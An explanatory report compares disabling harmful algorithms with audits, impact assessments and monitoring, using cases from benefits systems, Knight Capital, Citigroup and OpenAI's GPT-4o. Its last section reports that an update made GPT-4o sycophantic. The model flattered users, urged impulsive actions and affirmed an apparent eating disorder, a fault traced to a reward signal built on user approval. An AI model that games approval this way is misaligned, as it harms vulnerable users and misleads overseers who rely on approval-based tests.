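# Switching off harmful algorithms compared with audits, impact assessments and ongoing monitoring

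## Disabling an algorithm, and the safeguards it is compared with

Public bodies and companies use algorithms to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a benefit, a job interview or extra medical care, and whom to investigate. Some of these systems treat people wrongly. Organisations can switch off a harmful system, and often say so in response, but it keeps producing decisions until somebody notices the harm and decides to act. They can also test and audit a system, assess its likely impact before launch, or monitor it in use. How far switching a system off protects people depends partly on what harm these other safeguards would have revealed sooner.

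An algorithmic decision system, in a deliberately broad definition, is software that makes a decision about a person or gives whoever makes the decision a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets out the systems that federal rules cover, uses a similar test of whether a system replaces or assists human judgement. Rules that officials wrote by hand count as much as a neural network does, and a system still counts if an officer makes the final decision with its score or summary to hand. Canada excludes software that only performs a calculation or applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That distinction may mean little to the people affected, since a simple calculation can also do harm when officials run it on the wrong figures.

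### Four ways to disable a system

Disabling an algorithm means stopping its use, and it takes four forms. A pause leaves the system intact and ready to restart. A rollback returns it to an earlier version, which helps only when an update introduced the fault. Withdrawal takes the system out of use indefinitely, but the owner keeps the code and data and can bring it back. Deletion destroys the model itself. The owner usually makes the choice, but the law can force it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that break its rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page.

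The US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, has a short history of ordering companies to delete algorithms. It required the photo-app developer Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos. The company had ninety days to comply and reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe an earlier order, from 2019, that required Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from consumers' data. In both cases the regulator objected to how the company had obtained or used the data, and neither order was based on a count of wrong decisions about people. The cases therefore show that a regulator can compel deletion, but they are little guide to how quickly anyone would order it for a system that harms the people it sorts.

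### Audits, impact assessments and monitoring

People use "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a guide by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the data science charity DataKind UK, separates several practices that go by these names according to when they happen and who does them. The table follows the same approach and adds monitoring and disabling.

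| Safeguard | When it acts | Who performs it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm audit | Before launch or at any later point | The owner, a hired firm, a regulator, researchers or journalists | Whether a fault reaches people, or how soon someone learns of it |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Normally before launch | The organisation that builds or buys the system | Whether to launch, in what form, and with what plan for stopping |
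| Ongoing monitoring | Throughout use | Mostly the organisation that runs the system, sometimes its supplier | How soon someone learns of a fault |
| Disabling | After a decision to stop | The owner, sometimes under orders | How long the harm continues after that decision |

An algorithm audit is a structured check of a system's outputs, data or design against stated criteria, by its owner or an outsider. Bias audits have the longest record. In these, researchers or journalists feed cases into a system already in use and compare the outputs, usually without seeing the code. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three commercial products that classified faces by gender, and found the most errors for darker-skinned women. A repeat audit a year later found that all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps in error rates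 between groups. Inspecting a whole system, including the staff and procedures around it, needs the owner's co-operation or a regulator with the power to require it.

Auditors find only what they test for. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK point out that a system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate in some other way. Most bias auditors also look only once or twice at software that its owner keeps changing. A weak audit may do more harm than none, because a clean report gives an organisation a reason to disbelieve the first complaints. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites a privacy assessment from Google that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company over several of its services in the same period.

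An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented review, normally before deployment, of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The people responsible for the system usually carry it out themselves, so they can examine details that outsiders never see, but they are also judging their own project. The main advantage of assessing a system this early is that the organisation can still drop it easily, because nobody relies on it yet. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK found a lack of evidence that such assessments work in practice. They also noted that an owner may be free to ignore the result, as when Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its part in events in Myanmar and then acted against its recommendations.

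Ongoing monitoring is repeated measurement of a deployed system's inputs, outputs and effects, with thresholds that trigger action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, explains why tests before release cannot replace it. Developers run those tests mostly in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use, and many AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input. The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and mainly concerns generative AI. It found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but very little on how to do it. Participants complained of missing standards and said that it was often unclear what to measure.

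### The case for correcting algorithms afterwards

If algorithms are easy to correct, it might be reasonable to launch them, watch for problems and fix them. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, by the economist Mullainathan (2019), is the best-known defence of this view and is based on two of his own studies.

One was an experiment on human bias. He and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and gave half of them, at random, a distinctively black name. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers had to build a bank of invented applicants, collect advertisements every day, fax the résumés and set up telephone numbers with voicemail, and it took months to get their first data point.

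The other study concerned an algorithm that US health systems use to pick out the sickest patients for extra help, and which has affected roughly a hundred million people. Its designers had measured sickness by spending on health care. Because American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated black patients' risk. Removing the distortion would more than double the number of black patients who receive the extra help. Mullainathan and his co-authors needed no disguise to find this out, because they could check what the algorithm would do with each of several hundred thousand patients and compare the results by race.

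The two cases differed just as much in how the bias could be repaired. The résumé experiment showed bias on average but did not identify any single firm as at fault, and training against implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best. For the health algorithm, the researchers and the manufacturer each built a corrected prototype. The researchers then offered health systems free help building an unbiased replacement, and many accepted.

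Mullainathan attached conditions to this claim that people who repeat the title often leave out. He wrote that discrimination by algorithm is easier to find and fix given "proper regulation", and that the United States did not have it. Organisations would have to carefully store the inputs to their algorithms, including the data used to build and test them, much as financial firms already keep and report records of their business. A well-funded agency with highly trained auditors would have to examine the stored material.

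Mullainathan's argument is convincing about what happens once a competent person examines an algorithm, but much weaker on how soon that happens. The health algorithm was already in very wide use when his team published, and they could test it only because they had suitable data, which outsiders often lack. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that critics frequently could not query the system or obtain realistic data about the people it affected. Many harmful systems ran for months or years before the public knew they existed. Scale also weakens his argument. A faulty algorithm repeats its error wherever a customer has installed it, so it can affect more people than a prejudiced manager at one firm. His proposal amounts to compulsory auditing, which requires much more than the ability to switch an algorithm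 off.

### Counting the harm before shutdown

Three delays separate the first harmful decision from the last. The detection delay is the time between an algorithm's first harmful decision and the moment someone able to act knows of the harm. The words "able to act" matter, because a claimant who can see that her payment is wrong usually has no power to stop the system. The decision delay is the time between that knowledge and the decision to stop. The execution delay runs from the decision to the last harmful output. With all three in weeks:

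**harmful decisions before shutdown = decisions per week × harmful share × (detection delay + decision delay + execution delay)**

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening for a far more extreme danger. The formula counts the time staff spend understanding the problem as part of the decision delay. They add that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause, which reduces the decision delay to almost nothing.

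In an invented example, an agency's algorithm makes 1,000 decisions a week, of which 50 (5%) are harmful. Detecting the harm takes 100 weeks, deciding to stop takes 50 and shutting the algorithm down takes 2.

| Invented case | Weeks of harm | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the off switch | 100 + 50 + 2 = 152 | 7,600 |
| The same, with instant execution | 100 + 50 + 0 = 150 | 7,500 |
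| Monitoring that cuts detection to 8 weeks | 8 + 50 + 2 = 60 | 3,000 |
| An audit before launch that catches the fault 60% of the time | 152 if the audit misses it | 3,040 on average |
| Audit and monitoring together, if independent | 60 if the audit misses it | 1,200 on average |

A perfect off switch, one that works the instant somebody presses it, saves 100 harmful decisions out of 7,600. Organisations that praise the speed of their shutdown procedure are talking about the smallest term in the sum, at least when the other delays run to months. (In a business where software acts thousands of times a minute, the proportions can look quite different.)

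On average, the audit and the monitoring leave almost the same number of harmful decisions. Monitoring leaves about 3,000 every time. The audit leaves none in six cases out of ten, provided the owner repairs the fault before launch, and the full 7,600 in the other four. The figure of 1,200 for the two together depends on the assumption that they fail independently, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if the auditors and the monitoring team both check error rates by sex, both will miss a fault that affects people with irregular incomes. If monitoring misses every fault that the audit misses, the two together leave 3,040, the same as the audit alone.

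The table has no row for impact assessment because nobody has a good figure for its effect. In principle, an assessment could change any part of the formula, since it might lead the organisation to drop the project, limit it to fewer decisions, lower the harmful share by changing the design, or decide in advance who may stop the system.

The formula is crude in other ways. It treats the harmful share as constant from the first day, but some systems start well and go wrong later when the people or the data change. It gives a small underpayment the same weight as a wrongful accusation of fraud. It also omits residual harm, which continues after an organisation disables the algorithm, such as debts, records or lost places that nobody has reversed. That omission is serious because most owners in the cases Johnson and colleagues examined never reconsidered the decisions they had already made.

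### What replaces the algorithm

In the invented example, an agency that switches off its algorithm still has 1,000 decisions to make the next week. The process that takes over, called the fallback, may be human staff or an older system, and it will also make mistakes. If 3% of human decisions are harmful, staff will make 30 harmful decisions a week, compared with the algorithm's 50. Switching off therefore prevents 20 harmful decisions a week rather than 50. Instant execution takes effect two weeks sooner, which prevents a net 40 harmful decisions rather than 100.

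If human staff made harmful decisions at a rate of 6%, switching off the algorithm would add 10 harmful decisions a week. That possibility is worth taking seriously because employers favoured white names in Mullainathan's résumé experiment, and employers like these would take over from a hiring algorithm. This doesn't mean a biased algorithm should stay in use, since a corrected version may be better than both the biased one and human staff. There may also be too few staff to replace the algorithm, leaving people to wait months for a decision.

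Organisations seldom know their fallback's error rate, because they seldom measured it before they automated. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse a computed risk score for each case, and researchers at Stanford compared outcomes before and after the change. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK report that accuracy improved moderately among the cases that staff chose to investigate and fell slightly among those they turned away, with no large or consistent differences between racial groups. The study could not separate the effect of the score from that of the policies around it, and other reviews of the same tool have reached conflicting conclusions. Still, without some comparison of this sort, an organisation can't know how many harmful decisions it prevents by switching off an algorithm, or whether doing so makes matters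 worse.

### Institutional dependence and the decision delay

In the invented case with monitoring, the organisation spends 50 of the remaining 60 weeks deciding what to do, and 2,500 of the 3,000 harmful decisions are made during that time. Detecting harm sooner does not help much if the organisation then takes about a year to decide how to respond.

One reason it may do so is institutional dependence, which is an organisation's inability or unwillingness to work without an algorithm because it has built staff, skills, budgets or contracts around it. Dependence builds up through ordinary management. An agency automates a task, lets the caseworkers who used to do it leave, and counts their salaries as savings in the next budget. Other departments start to feed the algorithm's output into their own software, and soon there are new recruits who have never made the decision by hand. A manager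 who learns of a fault by then has to weigh a disputed harm against certain disruption. It is easier to ask for another review, but the algorithm makes 50 more harmful decisions each week the review continues.

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Johnson and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Owners dropped stand-alone products such as chatbots far more easily than algorithms embedded in a bureaucracy, where removal can have what they call a "domino effect" on everything connected to it. In Arkansas, an algorithm had cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and one of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessment. State officials resisted, and a court eventually ruled against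 the system. The process took three years, and officials then scrambled to create a new way of allocating care.

Dependence also makes the decision delay grow with the detection delay, whereas the formula just adds the two. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more of the old process disappears, and the harder it becomes to decide to stop. A warning in week 8 would probably reach an agency that still employs people who remember how to do the job. By week 100 they may have gone. Early detection then helps more than the table shows, because it also shortens the decision delay. The monitored agency's total would fall from 3,000 to 600 if it needed only 2 weeks to decide, and rise to 5,500 if dependence stretched the decision to 100 weeks.

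Owners can plan for some of this. Johnson and colleagues advise them to limit what depends on an algorithm and to budget for a back-up. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST guidance by the privacy group EPIC, NIST recommends protocols for decisions to "supersede, bypass or deactivate" a system. Such a protocol would set beforehand how much evidence is enough and who may act on it. Many organisations appear to have no such protocol. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan was for when monitoring detected an anomaly.

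## Knight Capital and the kill switches of financial markets

An off switch has the best chance of working in automated trading. Programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and a firm can see its holdings almost as quickly, so a serious fault soon shows up as a loss in the firm's own accounts. Stopping is also usually safe, because if one broker leaves the market for an afternoon, its customers can send their orders to another, and nobody misses a benefit payment or a medical appointment. Even so, on 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes before the firm stopped it, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

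### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong. The order settled a case brought against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that split a customer's order into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new scheme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new router code for it. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a count of the shares the child orders had already traded to determine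 when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count, and it did not test Power Peg afterwards.

From 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them, and the firm did not require a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded. From 212 small customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got a worse price than they otherwise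 would have and some got a better one.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails about a separate batch of early orders, with an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them.

After trading began, Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse because Power Peg was still on those servers and incoming orders still carried the flag, so all seven could now make the same error as the eighth.

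### Where the 45 minutes went

Detection took very little of the time. As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer order. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight's main monitoring screen did not help much, because it fell behind on busy days and did not show the limits staff were supposed to check the figures against.

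If detection means knowing that something was badly wrong, it took minutes at most, and nearly all of the 45 minutes was decision delay, while staff looked for the cause. The SEC did not record when anyone decided to stop the router or how long stopping it took, so the execution delay can't be separated out. Knight could most easily have prevented the harmful trading in the 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, but that time does not count as detection delay because the trading had not started.

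Institutional dependence does not seem to explain Knight's delay in disconnecting the router. The SEC's account contains no sign that managers defended the router or asked for another review. Knight had no written procedure for a serious incident, so its technology team tried to repair the system while the market was open. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so a rule to disconnect after five minutes of unexplained trading might have saved around $400 million. That figure is rough, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

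### The rules that surround the switch

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule, set out in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls that block certain orders. These are orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, have a price or size that looks wrong, or appear to duplicate another order. Brokers must also review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

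Knight did carry out reviews, but they were too narrow to give the firm much protection. Its compliance department concluded that the firm satisfied the rule after mostly listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Then in October 2011 another of Knight's systems sent price quotes based on leftover test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and its checklist but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

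Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading losses had already brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had not prepared for a faulty algorithm, even though few organisations have a stronger financial reason to stop one.

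*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, requires firms to have a kill switch ("kill functionality"). A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and trader responsible, since otherwise it would have to cancel everything or guess which orders to cancel. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch themselves or be in contact at all times with somebody who can use it.

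Most of the standard deals with what happens before and after anyone uses the switch:

- Before launch, the firm tests an algorithm away from its live systems and sets limits on how much it may trade. A person chosen by senior management reviews any material change to the live systems.
- During trading, automatic controls block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Another control disables a system that has repeated the same strategy too many times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
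- The trader and an independent risk team both watch the algorithm in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds of an event.
- Every year the firm assesses its own systems, tests whether they can handle twice the busiest volume of the previous six months, and corrects any deficiencies it finds. Internal auditors check the report and senior management approves it.

The switch needs this much support partly because it can only cancel orders that have not yet traded. Knight's router was completing trades continuously, so cancelling the waiting orders would have left the completed trades and the faulty program in place. The EU standard therefore requires separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and for managing the positions it leaves behind. The shutdown must also not disrupt the market, since stopping an algorithm is usually but not always safe.

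Exchanges also have kill switches. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so, or when the orders are erroneous duplicates. A firm that has lost control of its software can therefore ask the exchange to cancel its orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. Two UK regulators later fined the business a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a nearly minute-by-minute account, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the history of the firm's controls. Citigroup's controls were far more extensive than those on Knight's router, so the case is a better test of the modern approach.

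The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The field the trader used to check the total normally multiplied the units by the index price, but its data feed was down, so it multiplied them by minus one. It showed −58,000,000, which looked like the right answer.

At 08:56 a pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click, without reading to the end. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

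| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entering the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The trading algorithm also unintentionally limited the sales, because it divided them into small pieces to spread them over the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended but about 0.3% of the erroneous total. Within five minutes of the start, an index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

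Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, a simple control that its New York counterpart had had since 2013. Such a block would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup added one in London, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Staff had widened its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 5%, it would have suspended more of the orders.

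The trading system generated 284 alerts between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, one for each oversized order, but they were almost useless. They went to a desk that normally monitored a different kind of trading and was covering for colleagues on leave. Its staff saw the market falling, rang other desks and checked the newswires to find out why, but they did not connect the fall with the orders on their own screen. A second monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

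The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, while looking at a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly. The cancellation took several attempts and went through at 09:10:30. The detection delay was a little over ten minutes, and the decision and execution delays together took about three and a half minutes. Knight's staff saw their problem at once but didn't know what to do about it, whereas most of the delay at Citigroup came before anyone who could act had noticed the mistake. The trader who found it could trace it to a box on the order screen.

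An earlier incident at the same firm makes its monitoring look even weaker. In May 2021 an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for a single share. Eighteen minutes later, Citigroup's IT staff had obtained approval to cancel and stopped the orders, but the firm had already sent more than a million. At that rate it must have been sending them for about half an hour, which suggests that the exchange took roughly 12 minutes to notice and that Citigroup had not noticed at all. A few months earlier, the firm had asked its technologists to turn off some risk checks that duplicated others, and a software bug had also turned off the check for repeated orders. The monitoring teams relied on that check for their alerts, so the check and the monitoring, which had looked like separate safeguards, failed together.

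Auditors had also examined Citigroup's controls more than once. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. That November they tested 31 controls in the business that included the London desk and rated 61% of them effective. The PRA had criticised the firm's controls repeatedly since 2018. By the end of May 2022, Citigroup had corrected a significant majority of the issues its reviewers had found, but a trader could still dismiss hundreds of warnings with a click.

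### Why regulators want limits as well

A person with a kill switch is too slow to stop some faults. The account in which Knight's unwanted positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the router about a second after the market opened, before a person could have reacted. Knight already used automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

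A limit also works without a diagnosis of the fault, because it depends only on how much the router has traded. But a tight limit blocks legitimate orders as well, which gives staff a reason to widen it, switch it off or click past it out of habit. Citigroup did all three in some form. A kill switch is still necessary for faults that stay within the limits, and for cases like Citigroup's, where the automatic controls stopped most of the order but left $24.6 billion of it free to trade.

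Recent reviews suggest that most trading firms now have such limits but do not always maintain them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, compliance staff poorly understood how they worked, or simulated tests covered too few market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator required attestations from two firms to ensure progress. The review is good evidence that the controls exist, but it is weaker evidence that they would work in an incident like Citigroup's, because it relied largely on the firms' own assessments, followed by data requests and meetings.

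The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, was more critical. In 2024 it co-ordinated a review of pre-trade controls, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls but their practices often diverged and were "not always robust". Its guidance isn't binding, but much of it would have applied directly to these two firms. A block that a trader can override does not count as a hard block, and overriding a soft one should take some effort, such as retyping the order. Firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, as Knight's did. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to an algorithm, including one that uses AI, can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

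### Where these conditions are missing

Much of this protection depends on features of trading that are absent when an algorithm decides about benefits, jobs or care. The most important may be that a trading firm loses money from its own mistakes. Knight's error appeared in its accounts within seconds. When software wrongly refuses a benefit, the claimant bears the loss and the agency's accounts show a saving. Some losses in trading also fall on others, and Knight's risk screens did not show the investors who got worse prices because of its error.

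Errors are also much easier to identify in a trading program than in a hiring or medical algorithm. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, which needs only arithmetic. An employer can't check a rejected job application this way, because it never finds out how the candidate would have performed. In medicine, the outcome may come too late for an alert to help.

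Pre-trade limits work best against sudden, extreme behaviour. A cap on quantity would not have stopped the US health algorithm that underestimated black patients' needs, because it made the same error consistently while operating at a normal volume. An agency could still use a similar limit to catch faults introduced by a software update. For example, it might cap the number of people whose payments the system can cut in a day before an official has to check a sample. This would catch a program that suddenly cut everyone's payments, but not one that had always treated a few people unfairly.

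Knight's customers could also fall back on another broker, but a claimant can't take an application to a different benefits office. Exchanges see all the orders a trading firm sends them, and in the EU they can cancel those orders themselves. A court or regulator might eventually do something similar for claimants, but it would take much longer.

Any organisation could easily adopt some of the safeguards Knight lacked. The SEC thought that a written procedure for double-checking the new code could have averted the incident, and a benefits agency can also have a second person check an update. The agency would find it harder than a trading firm to write a protocol for switching its system off, because it would also have to say how claimants will be paid in the meantime.

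## Withdrawing general-purpose AI models: GPT-4o in 2025, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

An AI developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people in about a day. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write text and produce software for whoever asks. They mostly don't make decisions about people the way a benefits algorithm does, but people act on their advice, and organisations build them into systems that do make such decisions. The developer usually hosts the model on servers it controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore replace or remove the model for everyone at once, which keeps the execution delay short.

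Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download them and run a copy. The developer can take down the download page but can't recall the copies. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but controls that work through a hosting company become less effective when people run a model on their own hardware.

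### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. It finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user, posing as someone with an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

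OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the fault, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second, more specific account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

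Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, including some of its behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those who got it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas here the user was the person at risk. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

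OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback began. An auditor who had read the Model Spec would have known to test for it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just started using in training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval.

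### From release to rollback

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, while users widely reported that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. The detection delay was about three days, the decision delay less than a day and the execution delay about one day.

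OpenAI withdrew the update much faster than Arkansas ended its home-care algorithm, which took three years. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare fault would affect many people. If one in 10,000 of them had a harmful conversation because of the update, that would be 50,000 people. This rate is hypothetical because OpenAI published no count of harmful replies. Neither of its accounts of the incident mentions trying to contact people who had received bad advice.

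The fault was also unusually easy to notice, because anyone could see the exaggerated praise. If the update had made GPT-4o slightly worse at recognising a medical emergency, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

The rollback removed only what the update had added, so users went back to a safer version that still had a related problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before April. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5.

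OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. Previously it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. Volunteers would try some new versions early, and OpenAI would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

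These promises address the main weakness in the process, which was that OpenAI gave too little weight to the testers' unease. However, OpenAI still decides for itself how much unease is enough to stop a release, and it did not state a threshold.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI presented the change as technological progress, not as a way to stop harm. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and thousands of people protested its removal within hours.

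Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the days around the change. About 13% expressed practical dependence, often from people who had built their work around how the model behaved. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion or friend. One user, who ran a creative business, called losing it without notice a huge blow. The posts were all in English, on one platform and from only 381 accounts, so the percentages are a better guide to the protest than to ChatGPT's users as a whole.

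Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that paying users would get GPT-4o back and promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it again (Willison, 2025). Altman also admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Businesses were less affected because OpenAI had kept the older models in its API, which other companies' software uses to access them.

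On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had more of the qualities users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. The percentage may understate how much users depended on GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. On a service of ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people.

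Apart from the few days in August, users kept GPT-4o for about six months longer than OpenAI first intended. In Arkansas the state resisted giving up its algorithm, whereas OpenAI was ready to withdraw its model and its customers objected. Customer resistance would matter more if a company were withdrawing a model for safety reasons. The people most attached to an overly agreeable model may be both the most at risk from it and the most distressed to lose it. Lai argues that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the result. A notice period would make the loss easier for these users but also prolong any harm.

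### The order of 12 June 2026

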